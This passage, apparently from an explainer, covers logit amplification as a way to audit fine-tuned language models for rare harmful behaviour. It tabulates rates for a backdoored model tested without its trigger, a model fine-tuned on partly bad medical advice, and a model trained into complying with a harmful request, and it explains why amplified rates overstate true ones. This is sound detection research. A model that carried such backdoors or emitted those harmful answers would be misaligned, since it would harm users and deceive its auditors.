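The method picks the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. If training made a token ten times as likely, the method makes it roughly ten times as likely again with α = 1, and about twice as likely with α = 0.3. These factors multiply across the tokens of an answer.

| Model | α | Ordinary rate of the behaviour | Amplified rate |
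|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A model with a planted backdoor, tested without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The first row concerns harmful answers to one question about an unhappy marriage. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has a section on the method, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses the same formula to recover facts that fine-tuning put into a model.

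The amplified rate is not an estimate of the ordinary rate, and Goodfire warns that it would be too high. In the table, amplification multiplied the rate by about 300 in one case and by 100 in another, although the second had the larger α. The factor depends on how much training moved the logits, on the prompt and on the length of the behaviour. Goodfire also chose α partly by how coherent the answers remained. In the third row, amplification after 5% of training correctly showed that the model would come to comply with one harmful request, but the amplified rate was four times the fully trained model's ordinary rate, which was 1 of 100 answers.

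Amplified rates from two fine-tuned models are not directly comparable either, because the same α produces a different shift in the logits for each fine-tune. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes this problem and instead measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For six fine-tunes of one base model, with the same prompt and the same kind of failure, the curves of failure rate against this divergence roughly coincided. The divergence is therefore a promising common scale, although this test of it was narrow.

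Amplification also magnifies any changes caused by the training seed. An auditor who finds harmful answers in an amplified model should therefore amplify a harmless fine-tune by a similar amount, if one exists, to see whether it gives them too. To measure how often the behaviour occurs without amplification, the auditor still needs answers from the unamplified model. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a million independent answers would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate that one model's rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value.
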